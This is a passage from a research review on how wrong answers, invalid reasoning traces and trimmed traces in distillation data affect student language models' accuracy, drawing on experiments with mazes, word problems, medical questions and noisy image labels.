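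Li and colleagues' student scored 89 percent on MATH after training only on correct solutions, so a ceiling effect could have hidden some harm from incorrect ones. A ceiling effect can't explain why Chandra and colleagues found no penalty on GSM8K, because their students scored between 38 and 70 percent after training on correct solutions. Shen and colleagues' results on MATH show that the penalty can be large even when the score after correct-only training is high.

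When scores are near zero, the share of the gain lost is a less stable measure than it may seem, because it divides one small, noisy number by another. With the standard loss, Yu and colleagues' smallest student scored 1.3 percent on AIME 2024 before training, 4.4 percent after correct-only training and 2.1 percent after wrong-only training. The penalty is only 2.3 points, but that is about three quarters of the gain. On the same test, the Llama student rose from 1.9 percent to 3.3 with correct solutions and to 4.4 with wrong ones, so it appears to have learned almost twice as much from the wrong ones.

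### Wrong labels in image classification

Some recent research on training image classifiers with wrong labels contradicts the idea that easy tasks tolerate more errors. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) used imperfect classifiers to label images, so that the mistakes fell on confusing images, as human mistakes tend to do, and then trained new classifiers on those labels.

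With clean labels, the classifiers reached 97.8 percent accuracy at telling cats from dogs and 87.7 percent on a medical task with tissue scans. As the labels got worse, accuracy fell faster on cats and dogs, the easier task. The pattern was similar across three 20-class tasks, where accuracy with clean labels was about 80, 65 and 55 percent.

Gu and colleagues suggest that classes in an easy task are well separated, so a wrong label distorts the data more than it does when the classes already overlap. But they measured the drop in points, and a classifier that starts with a higher score can lose more points, so part of the pattern may be a floor effect.

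They also found that pretraining on a large image collection made classifiers more tolerant of wrong labels for everyday images. It did not improve accuracy with noisy labels on the tissue scans, which look nothing like the pretraining images. This fits the view that relevant prior ability limits the harm from bad training data.

The harm also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) sorted 20,000 mislabeled images into five groups by how early a network learned the wrong label. They then trained new networks on the same 30,000 clean images plus one of the groups. About 12 percent of the labels were wrong in every set, but the wrong labels learned earliest did the most harm. A typical example is a photo of an airplane over the sea labeled as a ship. "Easy" here means that the network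 readily learns the wrong label, and the image itself may be ambiguous.

By analogy with classifiers trained on wrong labels, a plausible mistake that a teacher model repeats could harm a student model more than scattered errors would, even on easy problems. The analogy is loose because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps to learn from, while a classifier learns only from the label.

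### Errors in easy training problems

He and colleagues' results also suggest that wrong answers can do more harm in easy training data than in hard training data. On the same test, MATH, their student's score varied about twice as much across outcome error rates when it trained on subtasks as when it trained on hard problems. Some of the gap may come from the teachers, since He and colleagues describe using GPT-4o for the hard problems and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks.

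Short solutions limit the damage in a test because the student has fewer steps to get wrong. But in training data, short wrong solutions contain a higher proportion of bad steps. In He and colleagues' data, about 19 percent of the steps in wrong subtask solutions were bad, compared with 10 percent in wrong solutions to hard problems.

The number of wrong solutions can easily outweigh this difference. Suppose a teacher gets 5 percent of the easy problems and 65 percent of the hard ones wrong, and ignore any bad steps in solutions that reach the correct answer. Bad steps then make up about 1 percent of the unfiltered easy set (0.05 × 19 percent) and nearly 7 percent of the unfiltered hard set (0.65 × 10 percent). Filtering matters less on the easy set because the teacher rarely fails there, even though each failure may do more harm. This no longer holds if most of the easy solutions are wrong.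 In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, the student lost 30 points on grade-school problems when every training solution was corrupted.

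## Right answers reached by wrong steps

A correctness filter keeps solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps, as in the egg problem. These solutions are harmless if the student only has to give the right answer, but if its steps must also be correct, they do harm that the filter can't prevent.

The errors that pass the check may be mostly minor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 model-written traces that contained an error but still ended in the correct answer. In eight, the model made the error while exploring or repaired it before concluding. Another seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. Other researchers tested more severely whether the steps need to be true, by pairing correct answers with traces that were wrong throughout.

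### Traces from another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 maze. They wrote the traces with A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the one with the lowest value of $g + h$, where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. The trace records each cell as it enters and leaves the list. A program can check the trace by replaying it. The trace is valid only if every step is legal and the search leads to the path given as the answer.

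The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from correct traces followed by correct paths, and others from the same mazes and paths with each trace swapped for one from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved. Wilson and depth-first mazes have corridors without loops, cave mazes have open chambers, and random-wall mazes have scattered walls.

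| Training data | Wilson | Depth-first | Cave | Random-wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did at least as well as models trained on correct traces on the kind of maze they had trained on, and much better on some unfamiliar kinds. Training on these irrelevant traces also worked far better than training on none.

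Models trained on swapped traces may do better partly because models trained on correct traces produce malformed traces more often. Across all the test mazes, 31 percent of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct traces contained malformed text, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on swapped traces. A malformed trace causes a model that depends on it to fail, whereas a model trained on swapped traces has to work out the path from the maze itself.

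In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell as the swapped share rose, then recovered as the share approached 100 percent. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because a model can learn to ignore traces that are all irrelevant but can't easily tell which to use when only some are. A filtered set from a real teacher is also a mixture, mostly of sound traces, so it resembles the range where wrong traces lowered accuracy.

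Developers usually fine-tune pretrained models, and the results for one such model were different. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. On depth-first mazes, it scored 99.3 percent with correct traces, 76.6 percent with swapped ones and 78.2 percent with none. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped traces were worse than none on four. The researchers call these results largely consistent with the others, but the results suggest that pretrained models benefit from correct steps.

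### Wrong facts before the right answer

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned pretrained student models to answer questions about short texts. Correct training traces named the type of question, then quoted the fact needed to answer it. Wrong traces named the wrong type and quoted an irrelevant fact, but kept the correct answer.

One question asks where else a man worked while employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. According to the text, he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A student trained on wrong traces cited his work at an air force college in 1959, then correctly answered with the museum.

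The table shows answer accuracy after training without traces, with correct traces and with wrong traces. The last two columns show how accurate the students' own steps were after training on correct traces and on wrong traces.

| Dataset and student | Answers: none / correct / wrong | Question type: correct / wrong | Fact: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 / 52.9 / 63.9 | 47.1 / 20.4 | 79.0 / 56.9 |
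| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 / 39.6 / 45.6 | 39.1 / 18.8 | 79.4 / 73.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 / 82.0 / 79.3 | 60.0 / 21.6 | 81.2 / 75.5 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 / 26.3 / 20.3 | 60.4 / 6.9 | 40.6 / 52.5 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 / 33.7 / 28.9 | 59.9 / 20.0 | 21.4 / 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 / 94.4 / 95.2 | 60.6 / 17.8 | 24.7 / 0.0 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 / 94.4 / 86.2 | 61.7 / 3.5 | 24.7 / 0.0 |

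Students trained on wrong traces answered more accurately than those trained on correct traces in three of the seven comparisons, though one of those leads was only three questions. On average, training on correct traces gave higher answer accuracy by about half a point. Wrong traces reduced the accuracy of the students' own steps much more. Accuracy in naming the question type fell by 20 to 58 points in every comparison, and accuracy in quoting the fact fell in five of the seven.

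Bhambri and colleagues suggest that student models learn the structure of a trace but not its meaning. However, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven cases, so the models' answers depended little on the traces, and wrong steps could do little harm.

### How this differs from training on wrong answers

These experiments might seem to support keeping wrong-answer solutions, but they test something else. If $x$ is the problem, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the training loss has two parts:

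$$L = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

If the trace is irrelevant but the answer is right, the second part trains the student to get the right answer from the problem alone, whereas a wrong answer trains it to answer incorrectly. A near-miss has mostly sound steps but a wrong answer, while a swapped maze trace has a right answer but no useful steps.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* compares training on different combinations of correct and incorrect steps and answers, using grade-school word problems. Accuracy fell least when corrupted steps were followed by a correct answer, more when both were wrong, and most when correct steps were followed by a wrong answer. This order is partly due to the scoring, which is based only on the final answer. But correct steps did matter on these problems, because corrupting them lowered accuracy even when every answer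 was right.

### Validity on longer problems

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how the need for correct steps changes with problem length. The study used computer-generated word problems of the kind Ye and colleagues had used to study corrected mistakes. The quantities each step should use are known, so a program can check every step.

In one problem, a solver must add the number of a manatee's salivary glands, 21, to the number of another of its organs, 18. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the answer is 16. Each salt marsh also has 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right answer, but the check rejects it.

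The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each length. The last two columns of the table come from the researchers' counts.

| Operations | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers with valid traces (%) | Invalid traces among correct answers (%) | Invalid traces among all answers (%) | Invalid traces that reach the right answer (%) |
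|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 41 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 32 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 32 |

At familiar lengths, nearly every correct answer had a valid trace. At 23 operations, almost a third of correct answers had an invalid trace, and about half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. A reader would have to compare these traces with the problem to find the mistake.

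The model did not get better at reaching right answers by wrong steps as the problems got longer. At 20 and 23 operations, about a third of invalid traces still ended correctly, but invalid traces became nearly three times as common. If a share $i$ of traces is invalid, a share $q$ of those reaches the right answer, and every valid trace does, the invalid share among correct answers is

$$\frac{iq}{iq + (1-i)}$$

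The same formula applies to the solutions that pass a correctness filter. Suppose one flawed solution in ten reaches the right answer. If 20 percent of a teacher's solutions are flawed, about 2 percent of those that pass are flawed. If 90 percent are flawed, as they might be on very hard problems, the share among those that pass rises to 47 percent. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a stricter filter with four checks, including one for quantities that change value between steps without explanation.

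The wrap-around arithmetic probably makes lucky answers more common than in ordinary mathematics. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 234 used a wrong quantity but still got the right value, and another 119 contained an error that was erased by a later multiplication by zero. Another 352 could not be parsed, which may be a problem with their format rather than their reasoning.

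The models also did worse than the original model did on this kind of problem. In the original model's 23-operation solutions, 76.8 percent had both a correct answer and a valid trace, so at most 23.2 percent of its correct answers could have had invalid traces. How often correct answers come with invalid traces therefore likely depends on how well a model has learned the task.

### Training on scrambled and swapped traces

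Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces followed by correct answers. In some training sets, they scrambled the words in only the first 10 or 30 percent of the sentences. In another, they swapped traces between problems, as in the maze experiment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Operations | Clean | 10% scrambled | 30% scrambled | Swapped | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
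| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Correct steps made no difference on problems with four operations, because the models could answer without any trace. The loss from swapped traces grew with problem length, reaching 43 points at nine operations and 79 at fifteen. It shrank on longer problems because the clean model also began to fail, while the swapped model was already near 15 percent, the score for always answering zero. This is the clearest evidence that wrong steps can reduce accuracy more on harder problems even when every training answer is right.

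The model trained on swapped traces solved 82 percent of a mixed test of problems with up to 15 operations, but most of those problems were short, and the model trained without traces solved 88 percent. In the mazes, by contrast, swapped traces had been much better than none. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same size, whereas longer word problems need more calculations in sequence. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next token, so it needs useful intermediate results in the trace.

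Scrambling the first 10 percent of sentences did not lower accuracy, although no trace from that model passed the check. The steps could still have been useful, because most of each trace was intact and the check rejects a trace for a single unreadable passage. Accuracy on long problems fell sharply when more of the true steps were missing. Differences of a few points between models are probably noise, since two runs with the same clean data differed by ten points at 23 operations.

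The researchers caution against applying results from small models and synthetic problems directly to the most capable systems. They also note that they checked only what the models wrote, not how the models computed their answers, so an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

### Correct-answer traces that teach badly

Even correct-answer traces from capable teachers can differ greatly in value. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied traces that continue after establishing the answer. They collected 4,780 correct-answer solutions to mathematics problems and had a 27-billion-parameter model delete the unneeded text after the conclusion, without rewriting anything.

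For a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, trimming one teacher's traces raised the average over three mathematics benchmarks from 36.3 to 45.7 percent, and trimming a second teacher's raised it from 41.1 to 49.8. Shorter training traces alone can't explain this, because when the researchers cut traces at random places by a similar average amount, the student scored only 29.0 percent. But the student trained on the first teacher's trimmed traces wrote responses little more than half as long, so some of the gain may come from stopping once it had the answer.

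The evidence is weaker for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, whose average rose by about 2 points. Most of that gain came from two or three extra problems on the small AMC23 test, and the student's MATH score fell by 1.4 points with the first teacher.

The Llama student's gain is still larger than most of the accuracy penalties on mathematics benchmarks from training on wrong answers. A penalty can therefore look small because the correct-answer traces are poor training data. Trimming both sets of traces before training would show how much this affects the penalty.

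### What final-answer scores miss

A student model's answers can improve while its reasoning steps get worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger teacher's solutions to medical exam questions. Accuracy, measured on the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question, rose from 74.7 to 84.4 percent. The share of steps that a judging model marked wrong also rose, from 30.6 to 50.3 percent. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same pattern.

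The teacher's step error rate was only 17.3 percent, so copying alone does not explain the student's errors. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to imitate expert explanations without the knowledge to get each claim right. Its step error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even on questions it answered correctly both before and after training.

The increase was also larger on questions that were harder for the student. It was 6 points where the student's most common answer before training was correct, 11 points where the correct answer was its second most common, and 20 points where it was the third. The third group was small, and the increase was about 14 points on the few questions that were harder still.

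The steps do not always get worse. Their error rate barely changed on a set of science questions with short explanations, and it fell for a weaker student that had much more to learn from the teacher. On GSM8K, it rose only from 6.7 to 11.3 percent. Medical questions may be unusually prone to worsening steps, because checking only the chosen option leaves many claims in the explanation unchecked.

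Twist, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found a more extreme failure, in which reasoning models fine-tuned on ordinary answers without traces could stop writing valid traces altogether while still giving plausible answers. But strict checks can exaggerate a problem. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), which uses a proof-checking program on logic problems, found that correct labels often came without fully correct traces. However, a trace could fail because of one bad branch that the model had abandoned.

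None of these studies compares the reasoning steps of students trained on correct-answer solutions with those of students trained on wrong-answer solutions from the same teacher. Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured their penalties by final answers, so they may have missed some harm to the steps. Suppose one student reasons soundly on 40 percent of hard problems and gets the rest wrong. Another reasons soundly on 25 percent and reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning on a fifth of the rest. Both score 40 percent, but more than a third of the second student's correct answers come from unsound reasoning. On an easy test where both students reason soundly 95 percent of the time, right answers reached by unsound reasoning could add at most 5 points to either score.
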